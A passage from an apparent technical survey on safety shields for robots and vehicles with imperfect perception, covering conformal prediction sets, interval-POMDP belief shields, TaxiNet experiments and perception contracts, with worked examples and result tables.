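|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8th | 0.45 | {left} |
| 90% | 9th | 0.10 | {left, centre} |
| 95% | 10th, which does not exist | 0 | {left, centre, right} |

With only nine examples, a prediction set with 95% coverage has to include every possible value. Excluding any value requires at least 19 examples for 95% coverage and 199 for 99.5%.

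The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that every order of the nine calibration images and the new one is equally likely. The new image's score is then equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, so it is among the lowest eight with probability 0.8. The guarantee holds for any network, but a bad one produces large sets.

The coverage is an average over possible calibration sets, but engineers usually have only one. At 90%, the threshold in the example is the largest of nine scores. The chance that all nine come from the lowest 60% of the network's long-run scores is 0.6⁹, or about 1%, so about one calibration set in a hundred gives a real coverage below 60%. *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) therefore calibrates to a stricter target, so that the desired coverage holds for 99% of possible calibration sets (a data confidence of c = 0.99).

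Coverage is also an average over states. If 5% of the images come from the edge of the taxiway and the network is wrong on all of them, the sets can still have 95% coverage overall. Those images matter most for a safety rule about staying on the taxiway.

### The conformal shield

Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, build a shield from such sets. They begin as if perception were exact. For every state s and action a, they compute the risk of a violation within H steps, as other probabilistic shields do. An action is acceptable in s if its risk is at most the threshold δ. At runtime, the network turns each image into a prediction set C, and the shield allows

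allowed(C) = the actions that are acceptable in every state in C

If the prediction set C contains the true state, every allowed action has a risk of at most δ in that state. A safety proof relies on this bound, which is not guaranteed without a state oracle. Using the prediction set makes the bound hold with a chosen probability.

In their taxiing model, the rule can leave the shield with no action to allow. Suppose the aircraft is at the far left of the taxiway and C contains two states, one with the nose pointing left and one with it pointing right. If the nose points left, the aircraft has to turn right, because going straight takes it off the taxiway and turning left rotates it too far. If the nose points right, turning right rotates it too far. No action is acceptable in both states, although each state has an acceptable action on its own.

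An empty set causes the opposite problem, because every action passes the test when there is no state in which it could fail. If the network in the earlier example rates the three positions at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, none reaches 0.45, and the 80% set is empty. A shield that uses this score needs a separate rule for empty sets, such as taking the fallback action.

Unlike a shield based on belief supports, this shield needs no list of the observations each state can produce. It also has no memory, because each set comes from the current image alone. In the cleaning robot's building, it would get the set {A, B} at every visit to an alcove, so it would never let the robot charge.

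### The aircraft-taxiing test

Scarbro and colleagues tested the shield on a version of TaxiNet, an established test problem in which a neural network uses camera images to keep an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. A small wheeled robot in a simulator stood in for the aircraft. They placed the robot at random on the taxiway and recorded 5,500 camera images with its true position and heading. They used 60% of the images to train the network, 10% for validation, 15% for calibration and 15% for testing.

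The network sorts each image into one of five positions across the taxiway and one of three headings, which gives 15 states. The aircraft always moves forward and can go straight, left or right. The chosen action happens with probability 0.9 and each of the other two with probability 0.05, which represents the effect of wind or faulty steering. A run fails if the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns too far from the taxiway's direction.

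The experiments tested coverages of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.995, risk thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and runs of up to 30 steps. With 825 calibration images and one score per image, a coverage of 0.995 puts the score threshold at the fourth-highest score, so the threshold depends on a few of the network's worst mistakes.

The results were computed without driving the robot. The researchers counted how often each true state led to each prediction set on the test images, and a model checker used those counts to compute the probabilities of failing, getting stuck and completing the run. It did so for an agent that picks the safest allowed action, one that picks at random and one that picks the worst. The baseline was a shield that treats the network's single best estimate as the true state.

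Higher coverage made failure less likely but also produced larger sets, which led to more stuck states. A lower risk threshold had a similar effect because it left fewer acceptable actions in each state. Above 0.95 coverage, the aircraft got stuck so often that it completed its run less often than with the simple shield, which never got stuck. Part of the reduction in failures at these settings came from runs that ended early because the aircraft got stuck.

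At 0.95 coverage, the aircraft seldom got stuck. It failed less often and completed more runs than with the simple shield, and lowering δ reduced failures further with only a small increase in stuck states. This is the best evidence that prediction sets do more than make the agent stop. Stopping is a reasonable fallback for an aircraft on a taxiway but not in flight.

### What the theorem covers

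The main theorem in the paper is about exact perception. Suppose the agent knows the true state, starts in a state where the shield allows some action, and can never reach a stuck state. Then, whatever allowed actions it takes, the probability of failure within n steps is at most

1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ

The proof is another induction. An allowed action leads to a safe state with probability at least 1 − δ. Since there are no stuck states, the shield allows some action there too, and the argument repeats. Each step multiplies the guaranteed probability of safety by 1 − δ.

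Scarbro and colleagues show that no better bound holds in general, using a system with one safe state and one action that fails with probability δ each time. The lookahead H is not in the formula, so looking further ahead does not improve the guarantee, although it may make a particular system safer.

The bound is weak for the thresholds in the taxiing test. With δ = 0.1 and n = 30 steps, it allows a failure probability of 0.96. To keep that probability below 0.05, δ would have to be about 0.0017.

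The condition about stuck states is also a real restriction. The paper constructs a system in which an allowed action leads to a stuck state with probability arbitrarily close to 1. A shield that always keeps the least risky action would avoid stuck states, but it would lose the guarantee, because in some states even the least risky action is dangerous.

Scarbro and colleagues do not prove a safety guarantee for imperfect perception. They would like to show that an allowed action has a true risk of at most δ with probability at least 1 − α, but they leave this and any bound on failure over a whole run to future work. Even the single-action guarantee would be optimistic, because the risk calculation assumes that the agent perceives everything correctly from the next step on.

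A bound for a whole run would also have to account for the chance of a miss at every step. Suppose each set contains the true state with probability 0.95. If misses are independent, all 30 sets in a run contain it with probability 0.95³⁰, or about 0.21. At a coverage of 0.995, the probability is about 0.86. It can be higher if misses cluster, as when glare lasts for several frames, but a bound can't rely on this. Without any assumption about how misses are related, the only safe method is to add up their probabilities and subtract the total from 1. This guarantees a probability of at least 0.85 at a coverage of 0.995, but gives no useful bound at 0.95, because 30 × 0.05 exceeds 1.

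A miss need not cause a failure, because the allowed action may still be acceptable in the true state. But a designer who wants all 30 sets to contain the true state with probability 0.95, however the steps depend on each other, has to set α to 0.05/30 at each step. With 825 calibration images, the threshold would then be the highest calibration score.

### The shield changes the states it has to recognize

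The calibration images come from a different distribution than the images that the shielded agent sees. In the formal description, Scarbro and colleagues collect them from an agent that has no shield and acts at random, and in the experiment they place the robot at random. The shield blocks some actions, so the shielded agent visits states in different proportions, and the calibration images are not exchangeable with the ones it sees. If both sets came from the same distribution, the claim about single actions would be easy to prove.

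Suppose 90% of the calibration images come from the middle of the taxiway, where the sets have 99% coverage, and 10% from the edge, where they have 60%. Average coverage is then 95.1%, but it falls to about 80% for an agent that spends half its time near the edge. A shield that keeps the aircraft near the middle would raise coverage, but training for reward can also lead the agent to places where perception is poor.

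Scarbro and colleagues suggest a loop in which engineers build the shield, run the agent with it, collect new images, recalibrate and start again. But each recalibration changes the shield, which changes the data again. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem in a related setting, where pedestrians respond to how a robot drives. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) looks for a safety margin at which the loop settles, meaning that driving with the margin produces the same data used to compute it.

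Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because the policy changes throughout training. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) notes that a threshold calibrated under one policy is valid only for that policy, and adds an allowance to the threshold so that it holds for the next one. This requires a known limit on how much the score can change between two policies that start from the same state. Such a limit is hard to justify for a neural network that reads images, since a slightly different view can produce a very different output.

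*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) works from the other end. It starts with a policy already known to be safe and limits how much more likely any behaviour may become under the new policy. By choosing this limit directly, the method avoids having to estimate how far the data have shifted, which is very difficult for high-dimensional data. The price is that the agent can depart only so far from the policy it started with. (Adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the threshold as errors come in, gives guarantees about averages over time, not about each run.)

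### Calibrating on whole rooms

Dixit and colleagues remove the dependence on the policy. Their robot must cross a room without hitting the furniture, using a pretrained detector that draws a box around each object. Each calibration example is a whole room rather than a single image. The room's score is the smallest margin that, when added around the predicted boxes, covers all the furniture from every position the robot could be in. Because the score is a worst case over positions, it does not depend on which ones the robot visits.

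In a new room, the enlarged boxes then contain the furniture from every viewpoint with probability at least 1 − α. This guarantee covers the whole run, so the chance of error does not accumulate from step to step. It also lets the robot combine views, because if every enlarged box contains the furniture, so does the region where the boxes overlap. The robot can treat everything outside that region as free space, so the apparent obstacles shrink quickly as it moves.

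In 100 simulated rooms, a robot calibrated in this way had no collisions. A comparison method calibrated on errors averaged over positions missed obstacles more often than its stated limit at every setting tested. The researchers then tested a four-legged robot in a real room with 30 arrangements of chairs, aiming for at least 85% safe runs. Their method enlarged the boxes by 0.73 m, and 90% of the runs were safe. The averaging method enlarged them by only 0.02 m, missed part of an obstacle in every run and hit a chair in half of them.

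The method assumes that obstacles do not move and that the robot knows its own position exactly, which limits its use in a shield. It no longer needs an oracle to locate the furniture, but it still needs one to locate the robot. In practice, "every position" means a fixed sample of positions, which the planner then uses. The calibration rooms must also resemble the new ones.

### One score for a whole run

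*Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) applies a similar idea to moving vehicles by calibrating on the error over a complete run, which gives a bound that holds at every sampling time with probability at least 1 − α. Only the runs have to be exchangeable, so errors within a run may depend on one another in any way.

Prediction sets can supply the error bound ε that the braking proof needs. Suppose engineers record 19 runs and note the largest error in the measured gap during each run. For 95% coverage, the threshold is the highest of the 19 values, say 0.8 m. If a new run is exchangeable with the recorded ones, its errors stay within 0.8 m throughout with probability at least 0.95. When they do, the theorem with bounded sensor error guarantees that the vehicle stays safe, provided that the theorem's other assumptions hold. At 10 m/s with an exact speedometer,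 the vehicle may accelerate when the measured gap exceeds 21.175 m.

The same circular problem arises here, because the recorded runs have to come from a vehicle that already uses the 0.8 m margin. One solution is to fix the margin, record 19 new runs with it, and deploy the vehicle only if none has an error above 0.8 m. The probability that the vehicle passes this check and then exceeds the margin on its next run is at most 5%. But the policy has to stay fixed from the check onward, so this method suits a trained agent better than one that is still learning.

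### Bounds that depend on the state

A single bound on perception error for a whole run has to be large enough for the place where the error is greatest. Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, divide the state space into M regions and give each its own bound. A run's score for a region is the largest perception error while the vehicle is in that region. They calibrate each bound so that a run exceeds it with probability at most α/M, which keeps the probability of exceeding any of the bounds during a run to at most α.

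A verification tool then computes reachable sets, which contain every state the system could be in at each step if its errors stay within the bounds. With probability at least 1 − α, the true state stays inside these sets for the whole run. If no set contains an unsafe state, the true state remains safe throughout the run with at least that probability.

Waite and colleagues tested the method on mountain car, a standard problem in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. A network estimated the car's position from blurred images, while the simulator supplied the exact speed. They simulated 4,000 runs of the finished controller and used half for calibration. The table gives the width of the widest reachable set over 90 steps at 95% coverage, on a track 1.8 units long.

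| Error bound | Widest reachable set |
|---|---|
| One bound for the whole track | 0.939 |
| A bound that varies with time | 0.225 |
| Seven regions of equal size | 0.203 |
| Seven regions chosen by an optimizer | 0.115 |

One bound for the whole track leaves the car's position uncertain by about half its length, which makes the bound useless for most safety rules. A follow-up by Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, also lets the optimizer divide α unevenly among the regions. They gave the time-based method more tuning data as well, which reduced its widest set to 0.177. The seven regions kept most of their advantage, but the computation took 256 hours or more, compared with about 48. On 2,000 held-out runs, the errors stayed within the bounds about 95% of the time, as intended.

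For a simulated racing car with a laser scanner, the gain was much smaller. The total area of the reachable sets was 2.456 m² with regions and 2.469 m² with the best time-based bounds. The guaranteed distance from the walls rose from about 20 to 21 cm.

These bounds depend on the true state, which a shield does not have at runtime. The shield could instead keep every candidate state s whose distance from the current estimate is within the bound for s's region. This prediction set contains the true state at every step of the run with probability at least 1 − α, so the conformal shield could take it as input without losing coverage as errors compound over successive steps.

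But both papers require calibration runs from the controller that will be deployed, and Waite and colleagues leave data from an exploring agent to future work. Dividing the state space does not remove this requirement, because a policy that stays longer in a region has more chances to make a large error there and may favour the part of the region where perception is worst. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* argues that error rates estimated separately for each true state avoid this problem, because they do not depend on how often the agent visits each state.

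## Shields that allow for uncertain perception error rates

Perception error rates form a table with a row for each true state and a column for each possible perception output. The entry Z(o | s) is the probability of output o when the true state is s. An agent that knew this table exactly could update its belief about the state with Bayes' rule, but engineers have to estimate the table from a limited number of labelled sensor readings. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* therefore replaces each entry with an interval and builds a shield that has to be correct for every table within those intervals.

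Their model, an interval POMDP, has the states, actions, observations and exact transition probabilities of an ordinary POMDP, but each error rate has a lower limit Z⁻(o | s) and an upper limit Z⁺(o | s) instead of a single value. Any table of error rates within these limits is possible, provided that each row adds up to 1. The robust shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead uses intervals for the transition probabilities and assumes that the state is known exactly.

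### How much labelled data the intervals need

Suppose engineers have n readings with true state s, and the perception system outputs o for k of them. The Clopper–Pearson interval for Z(o | s) excludes rates that would make a count this high or this low very unlikely. At its upper limit, a count of k or fewer has probability τ/2, and at its lower limit, a count of k or more has probability τ/2. The interval excludes the true rate with probability at most τ, whatever the sample size. Scarbro and Mangal chose it over the narrower Wilson interval, which can exclude the true rate with probability above τ in small samples.

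If an error never occurs in n readings, the upper limit on its probability is 1 − (τ/2)^(1/n), the same as for unseen transitions in the robust shield. For 100 such readings and τ = 0.05, the limit is 3.6%, or about one error in 28 readings.

That figure is for one entry. The taxiing model has 16 states and 16 outputs, so its table has 256 entries, and the guarantee holds only if all of their intervals contain the true values at once. The chance that at least one interval misses is at most the sum of the separate chances. To keep the total to 5%, each entry gets τ = 0.05/256, or about 0.0002, which raises the upper limit after 100 error-free readings to 8.8%. Bringing that limit down to 1% takes 919 error-free readings, 2.5 times the 368 needed for a single entry.

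The taxiing data come from *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), which has 11,108 labelled images covering five positions across the taxiway. The most common position has 4,084 images and the rarest has 398, of which the network classified 101 correctly. The interval for that success rate is 0.21 to 0.30 when computed alone, or 0.18 to 0.34 if the 5% chance of error is shared among 256 entries. More images would narrow the interval, but the network would still be wrong here about three times out of four.

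Unlike the coverage of a prediction set, these error rates should stay valid when the agent's policy changes, but only if the error rate is the same throughout each state. In the taxiing problem, one state covers a whole strip of the taxiway, so the rate could vary within it. Suppose the network is wrong on 5% of images from the inner half of a strip and 25% from the outer half. Data spread evenly across the strip would give a rate of 15%, but an agent that keeps to the outer half would face 25%, which a narrow interval around 15% would exclude.

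Smaller states reduce this problem but leave fewer images in each. If the 11,108 images were spread evenly over 16 states, the upper limit on the rate of an error that never occurred would be 1.3%. Splitting every state into four would raise the limit to 6.7%.

The intervals also assume independent readings, so a hundred consecutive video frames provide much less evidence than a hundred separate images. And they hold only for the conditions in which the engineers collected the data. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), a taxiing network recognised one state 964 times in bright images and mistook it for a neighbouring one 44 times. In dark images, it recognised the state 499 times and made the same mistake 621 times.

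### From one belief to a range of beliefs

The shield starts from a set C of safe states. An action is acceptable in state s if it keeps the system in C for the next step with probability at least γ. (This γ has nothing to do with the discount factor in reinforcement learning.) Under a belief b, the score of an action is the total probability of the states in which it is acceptable:

score(a) = Σ b(s), summed over all states s in which a is acceptable

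The shield allows an action if its score is at least β under every belief that fits the intervals and the history of actions and observations. An unlikely state therefore lowers the score only slightly, whereas in a shield based on belief supports it alone can rule out the action.

Scarbro and Mangal call the set of beliefs that the shield tracks the belief envelope. After an action a and an output o, each belief in it goes through three steps:

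1. **Prediction.** The dynamics model gives the probability of each next state before the sensor reading: y(s′) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s).
2. **Observation.** Each probability is multiplied by an error rate w(s′) from the interval for output o: u(s′) = y(s′) · w(s′).
3. **Normalisation.** Dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1 again: b′(s′) = u(s′) / Σ u.

This is Bayes' rule, except that w can take any value in its interval. The shield also allows the error rates to differ from one step to the next. This makes the envelope larger than it would be for a single fixed but unknown table, but it means the shield can update the envelope without storing the whole history.

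Their worked example has two states and no movement. To make it concrete, suppose an obstacle is either far from a parked vehicle or near it, and driving off is acceptable only if it is far. Before the reading, the probability of "far" lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The sensor has these error rates:

| True state | Output "far" | Output "near" |
|---|---|---|
| Far | 0.65 to 0.95 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| Near | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.60 to 0.80 |

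The sensor outputs "far". Since each row must add up to 1, some of the limits can be tightened. When the obstacle is far, the output "near" has a probability of 0.10 to 0.30, so "far" must have 0.70 to 0.90. When the obstacle is near, "far" must have 0.20 to 0.40. If p is the old probability that the obstacle is far, the new one is

p′ = p · w₁ / (p · w₁ + (1 − p) · w₂)

where w₁ and w₂ are the probabilities of the output "far" in the two states. The result is smallest when p and w₁ are as low as possible and w₂ is as high as possible:

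0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.28/0.52 ≈ 0.538

The opposite choice gives 0.54/0.62, or about 0.871. The range of 0.4 to 0.6 has become 0.538 to 0.871.

With β = 0.6, the envelope shield blocks driving off because the score could be as low as 0.538. A shield that kept a single belief, using the midpoint of every range, would compute a score of 0.727 and allow it. After a second "far" reading, the score is between 0.671 and 0.968, so the envelope shield also allows driving off.

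That last step relies on the model's assumption that, given the true state, an error in one reading does not affect the next. The assumption is still needed when the error rates can vary within their intervals, because a sensor that is wrong 30% of the time overall may be wrong 95% of the time just after an error.

### Making the update computable

The extreme cases are easy to find with two states, but with more states their number can grow exponentially with the number of steps, and the exact set of beliefs can have an irregular, non-convex shape. Scarbro and Mangal therefore compute a larger set using linear programming. Linear programming finds the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear constraints, but two parts of the update are not linear.

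One is the product u = y · w, in which both factors are unknown. If y is at least L and w is at least w⁻, then (y − L)(w − w⁻) cannot be negative. Multiplying this out gives a linear lower limit on u:

u ≥ w⁻ · y + L · w − L · w⁻

The upper and lower limits of y and w give three more inequalities of this kind. Together, the inequalities are called the McCormick envelope, and they allow every correct product along with some incorrect ones. In the example, if y = 0.5 and w = 0.8, the product is 0.40, but the inequalities allow anything from 0.39 to 0.41. The final range is still exact because the inequalities leave no slack at the ends of the ranges.

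The other is the division by the total. The Charnes–Cooper transformation removes this division without loss of accuracy by rescaling all the variables so that the total is fixed in advance.

The software then finds the smallest and largest possible probability of each state, and these limits define the new envelope. It solves one more linear program per action to find that action's lowest score. Since the envelope contains every belief that the exact calculation would produce, the shield may block more actions than the exact calculation would, but it never allows an action that the exact calculation would block.

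Keeping only the lower and upper limits on each state's probability discards information about how the probabilities vary together. For example, suppose there are four states and the belief is either (0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1) or (0.1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.4). An action that is acceptable only in the first two states has a 0.5 probability of being acceptable under either belief. But each state's probability ranges from 0.1 to 0.4, so the limits also allow (0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4), which lowers that probability to 0.2.

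Scarbro and Mangal measured this looseness on 200 taxiing runs by comparing the envelope's lowest score with the lowest among a sample of possible beliefs. The difference averaged about 0.05 per action. The figures for whole runs, which apparently use the largest difference in each run, have a median of 0.36 and a 90th percentile of 0.98. A difference of 0.98 means that the action scored near 1 under every sampled belief but near 0 under the envelope. Part of the difference may come from beliefs the sample missed.

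### The guarantee over a whole run

Suppose that all the intervals contain the true error rates, the run starts in C, and the shield always has an action to allow. Each allowed action is acceptable in the true state with probability at least β, and an acceptable action keeps the system in C with probability at least γ. Scarbro and Mangal conclude that the system stays in C for H steps with probability at least (βγ)^H. The intervals themselves are right with data confidence c, so the full guarantee has two layers:

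Pr over data sets [ Pr over runs (safe for H steps) ≥ (βγ)^H ] ≥ c

This is a statement about the true state. Scarbro and colleagues had proved a bound of the same form, (1 − δ)ⁿ, only for agents with exact perception, and the factor β now accounts for perception errors. Over 20 steps, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is:

| | γ = 1 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| β = 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.67 |

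A threshold of 0.95 guarantees safety for only about a third of runs. To guarantee it for 95% of runs, β would have to be about 0.9974, even with γ = 1.

One step of the proof in the appendix needs an extra condition. The shield ensures a score of at least β given the history of actions and observations, but the proof uses β as if it also applied given that the run has stayed in C so far, which the history does not reveal. Suppose there is a 0.5 probability that an aircraft has already left C and come back. If the proposed action is acceptable in all of those cases and in 90% of the others, the score is 0.95, but among the runs that never left C it is only 0.90.

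The step is valid if the system can never return to C after leaving it and no action counts as acceptable outside C. Excluding the failed runs can then only raise the score. This condition is reasonable for a crash but not for a vehicle that briefly exceeds a speed limit. Without it, adding up the risks of the individual steps still limits the probability of leaving C to H(1 − β) + H(1 − γ). With β = 0.99 and γ = 1, this guarantees a probability of at least 0.80 of staying in C over 20 steps, instead of 0.82. With β = 0.95, the limit reaches 1, so it guarantees nothing.

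The experiments also do not establish the data confidence. Scarbro and Mangal use intervals at the 5% level and do not say that they divided the 5% among the entries. If each of the 256 entries has its own 5% chance of a miss, the chances add up to 12.8, which is more than 1, so the argument gives no lower limit on c. The real confidence would be higher than that sum suggests, partly because a true rate of zero always lies inside its interval, but the 95% figure would still not be established.

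This does not affect the measured failure rates, because the simulated sensors' error rates always fell within the intervals. The simulations therefore measure how well the shield works when the intervals are correct, but not how often they are correct.

### Five shields on four problems

Scarbro and Mangal tested the shield on four problems. TaxiNet has 16 states and 16 outputs. Obstacle has 50 states but only three observations. CartPole, the pole-balancing task, has 82 states and 82 outputs. Refuel is the largest, and they modified its observations to hide the quantities that determine whether a collision or an empty tank is imminent.

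They compared five shields:

- **Envelope** is the shield described above.
- **Single-Belief** keeps one ordinary belief, based on the estimated error rates without intervals.
- **Forward sampling** keeps 500 possible beliefs and tries 100 sampled sets of error rates at each step. It can miss the worst case, so it has no guarantee.
- **Observation** uses only the latest output.
- **Support** is the belief-support shield of Carr and colleagues, computed from the estimated error rates.

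The agent was a deep Q-network trained without a shield. Its input was its last ten observations and actions. If a shield blocked its choice, a random allowed action replaced it. Each run ended in failure, in a stuck state, or safely at a time limit of 15 to 30 steps.

In the "uniform" regime, the simulator drew new error rates from the intervals at every step. In the "adversarial" regime, it used one fixed set of error rates, chosen to cause as many failures and stuck states as possible. The search was small, with at most ten rounds of ten candidates and five test runs per candidate. It targeted the Envelope shield where that shield could run, and the other shields were then tested with the same error rates. The true worst case could therefore be considerably worse.

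The tables give the percentage of runs that failed, then the percentage that got stuck. For each shield with a threshold, they show the value of β that had the fewest failures of the nine values tested, with 200 runs each.

Uniform regime (failed / stuck):

| Shield | TaxiNet | Obstacle | CartPole | Refuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope | 25.5 / 21.5 | 5.5 / 80.5 | too slow | too slow |
| Single-Belief | 35.5 / 15.5 | 16 / 52.5 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 84 |
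| Forward sampling | 26.5 / 26.5 | 8.5 / 86 | 0.5 / 0 | 0 / 100 |
| Observation | 8.5 / 91.5 | 1 / 99 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 97.5 |
| Support | 9 / 91 | 1 / 99 | 1.5 / 0 | too large |

Adversarial regime (failed / stuck):

| Shield | TaxiNet | Obstacle | CartPole | Refuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope | 27 / 34.5 | 7.5 / 78.5 | too slow | too slow |
| Single-Belief | 37.5 / 14 | 12 / 56.5 | 3 / 0 | 0 / 58.5 |
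| Forward sampling | 34.5 / 22 | 8.5 / 79 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 89 |
| Observation | 8.5 / 91.5 | 2 / 98 | 1.5 / 0 | 0.5 / 94.5 |
| Support | 3.5 / 96.5 | 2 / 98 | 1.5 / 0 | too large |

On TaxiNet, the Envelope shield's failure rate was about 10 percentage points lower than Single-Belief's in both regimes. Envelope completed slightly more runs in the uniform regime (53% compared with 49%) but fewer in the adversarial regime (38.5% compared with 48.5%). With 200 runs, each figure has a margin of error of about 6 or 7 points.

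A second TaxiNet experiment weakens the case for the envelope. Scarbro and Mangal varied the confidence level of the intervals and found that it mattered much less than β. With β = 0.9 and adversarial error rates, the best Envelope setting failed in 27% of runs and got stuck in 19.5%, while the best Single-Belief setting failed in 29.5% and got stuck in only 0.5%. The difference in failure rates is too small to be meaningful.

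The Support shield had no winning support on TaxiNet, even though it treated any error that never occurred in the data as impossible. It is unclear how 9% of runs could still fail in that case. Perhaps the aircraft moves once before the first check.

On CartPole, the choice of shield hardly mattered. On Refuel, the results depended mostly on the threshold β. With β = 0.5, the Observation shield failed in 3% of runs, never got stuck and completed 97%, more than any other shield. This is probably because it rarely intervened at that threshold and the trained agent seldom failed even without a shield.

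The Envelope shield, the only one whose guarantee allows for uncertain error rates, ran only on the two smallest problems. On TaxiNet, it averaged 83 milliseconds per decision, compared with 21 milliseconds for forward sampling and 9 microseconds for Single-Belief. On Refuel, even forward sampling took 384 milliseconds.

### Comparison with the conformal shield

For this comparison, Scarbro and Mangal ran TaxiNet with the perception data from the earlier conformal study. The belief shields received the network's best estimate, and the conformal shield received the matching prediction set. These are the settings with the fewest failures in the uniform regime:

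| Shield | Failed | Stuck | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, 99.5% coverage | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
| Envelope | 32% | 46% | 22% |
| Single-Belief | 47% | 15% | 38% |
| Forward sampling | 48% | 26% | 26% |

At 95% coverage, the conformal shield never got stuck but failed in 75% of runs. The adversarial results were similar, with 15.5% failures and 84% stuck runs at 99.5% coverage, and 39% and 41% for the Envelope shield. (The margins of error printed for the belief shields correspond to 100 runs each rather than the stated 200.)

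Envelope, Single-Belief and forward sampling can use a clear image from a moment earlier to interpret an ambiguous one, while the conformal shield has no memory. This helps explain why those three completed more runs, but none of the shields made this version of the taxiing problem safe.

### Why fewer failures often mean more stuck runs

A shield's failure rate can be low partly because a run that gets stuck can no longer fail. On TaxiNet, the Observation shield had one of the lowest failure rates, 8.5%, but all its other runs got stuck, so none finished safely.

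Among runs that did not get stuck in the main TaxiNet test with uniform error rates, 32% failed under the Envelope shield and 42% under Single-Belief, so the envelope did more than stop runs early. In the comparison with the conformal shield, the rates were 59% for Envelope, 55% for Single-Belief and 86% for the conformal shield. There, Envelope had a lower overall failure rate than Single-Belief only because more of its runs got stuck. Excluding stuck runs can also mislead, because they may be the most difficult ones.

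The rest of the trade-off comes from states that have no acceptable action in common, like the two headings of the aircraft at the edge of the taxiway. If the belief is 0.6 to 0.4, the better action scores 0.6, and the shield allows no action if the threshold is higher than that. Intervals make this more likely because each action is scored by its own worst case. With the range of 0.538 to 0.871 from the two-state example, one action scores 0.538 and the other 0.129, so the two scores no longer add up to 1.

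An agent that can safely wait does not have this problem, because waiting is acceptable in every state and always scores 1. The taxiing aircraft cannot wait, so it must choose a direction before it can take another image.

The shield also doesn't plan ahead to avoid ambiguity. It uses rules computed for an agent with exact perception to check whether an action is acceptable now, but it doesn't check whether it could allow any action under the next belief. A belief-support shield does, which is why the cleaning robot looked at the coloured wall first. Scarbro and Mangal started from an exact-state shield because computing one directly over beliefs with interval error rates scales poorly.

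Whether a stuck run is better than a failed one depends on the fallback action. Scarbro and colleagues suggest aborting the operation or returning control to a person, and treating a stuck state as an early warning that autonomous control has become risky. They also recommend measuring before deployment how often stuck states occur. CartPole has no such fallback, because the pole falls if the controller does nothing.

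Some of the trade-off would remain even with a state oracle. Heck and colleagues built a pessimistic shield, which assumes that the agent would have behaved as dangerously as possible in the states it could have reached by chance but didn't. In practice, this shield allowed only the actions that a shield with no tolerance for added risk would allow. Their optimistic shield, which assumes the safest possible behaviour in those states, blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions but has a weaker guarantee.

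A fixed threshold at every step adds to the problem. With β = 0.9974, a single ambiguous moment can block the agent even if the other 19 steps carry no risk. The shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead has a violation budget for the whole run. After each action, it assigns a budget to every possible next state, and the average of these budgets must not exceed what was left. With 0.05 remaining and two equally likely next states, it could assign 0.09 to the difficult one and 0.01 to the easy one. An agent could then accept a 4% risk once and act cautiously for the rest of the run. But this shield depends on identifying which state the agent has entered, and imperfect perception often leaves that uncertain.

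## Verifying the whole loop with a model of the perception system

Shields check actions while the system runs. The alternative is to prove before deployment that the camera, the perception network, the controller and the physics are safe in combination. One round of this loop takes the true state s to

s′ = f(s, π(ψ(cam(s, w))))

Here cam is the camera, w is the lighting, weather and everything else that affects the image, ψ is the perception map, π is the finished policy and f is the dynamics model.

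Verification tools can process f and, if it is small enough, π. The camera is the obstacle, because no specification gives the set of images that a state can produce. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) points out that the rule "the vehicle stays in its lane" is easy to write down, but a lane is hard to define by the brightness of its pixels. Tools for verifying neural networks don't solve this, because they typically prove that the output stays stable under small changes to one given image, while a car will encounter images unlike any in the test set.

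Researchers therefore replace the camera, or both the camera and the network, with a model that a verifier can process, and prove that the loop containing this model is safe.

### Perception contracts

A perception contract gives, for each true state s, a set M(s) of estimates that the perception system may return. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) defines it by two conditions. Correctness requires that if s satisfies the invariant J and the controller acts on any estimate in M(s), the next state also satisfies J. Conformance requires that the real system's estimate lies in M(s) in all the weather and lighting that the contract covers.

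If both conditions hold, the true state never leaves J, by the usual induction. Software can prove correctness because it involves only the controller and the physics, but engineers can only test conformance, which involves the camera.

For example, suppose a car drives along a straight lane at an offset of y metres from the centre, and it is in its lane as long as |y| ≤ 1. At each step the controller reads ŷ = y + e, where e is the error, and moves the car back by half the measured offset:

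y′ = y − ŷ/2 = (y − e)/2

The car stays in its lane if |y − e| ≤ 2, so an error of up to 2 − |y| in either direction is harmless. At the right edge, this limit is 1 m. If the camera places the car at the centre when it is at the right edge, the car drives straight and stays in the lane. If the estimate is 1.2 m too far left, the car steers right and ends up 1.1 m from the centre, outside the lane.

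A single error bound ε for the whole lane would have to be 1 m, but the contract allows 2 m at the centre. The limits also depend on the chosen invariant. The table compares staying in the lane with the stricter rule that the car must never move further from the centre.

| True offset | Largest error, staying in the lane | Largest error, never moving outward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 2 m | 0 m |
| 0.5 m | 1.5 m | 0.5 m |
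| 1 m | 1 m | 1 m |

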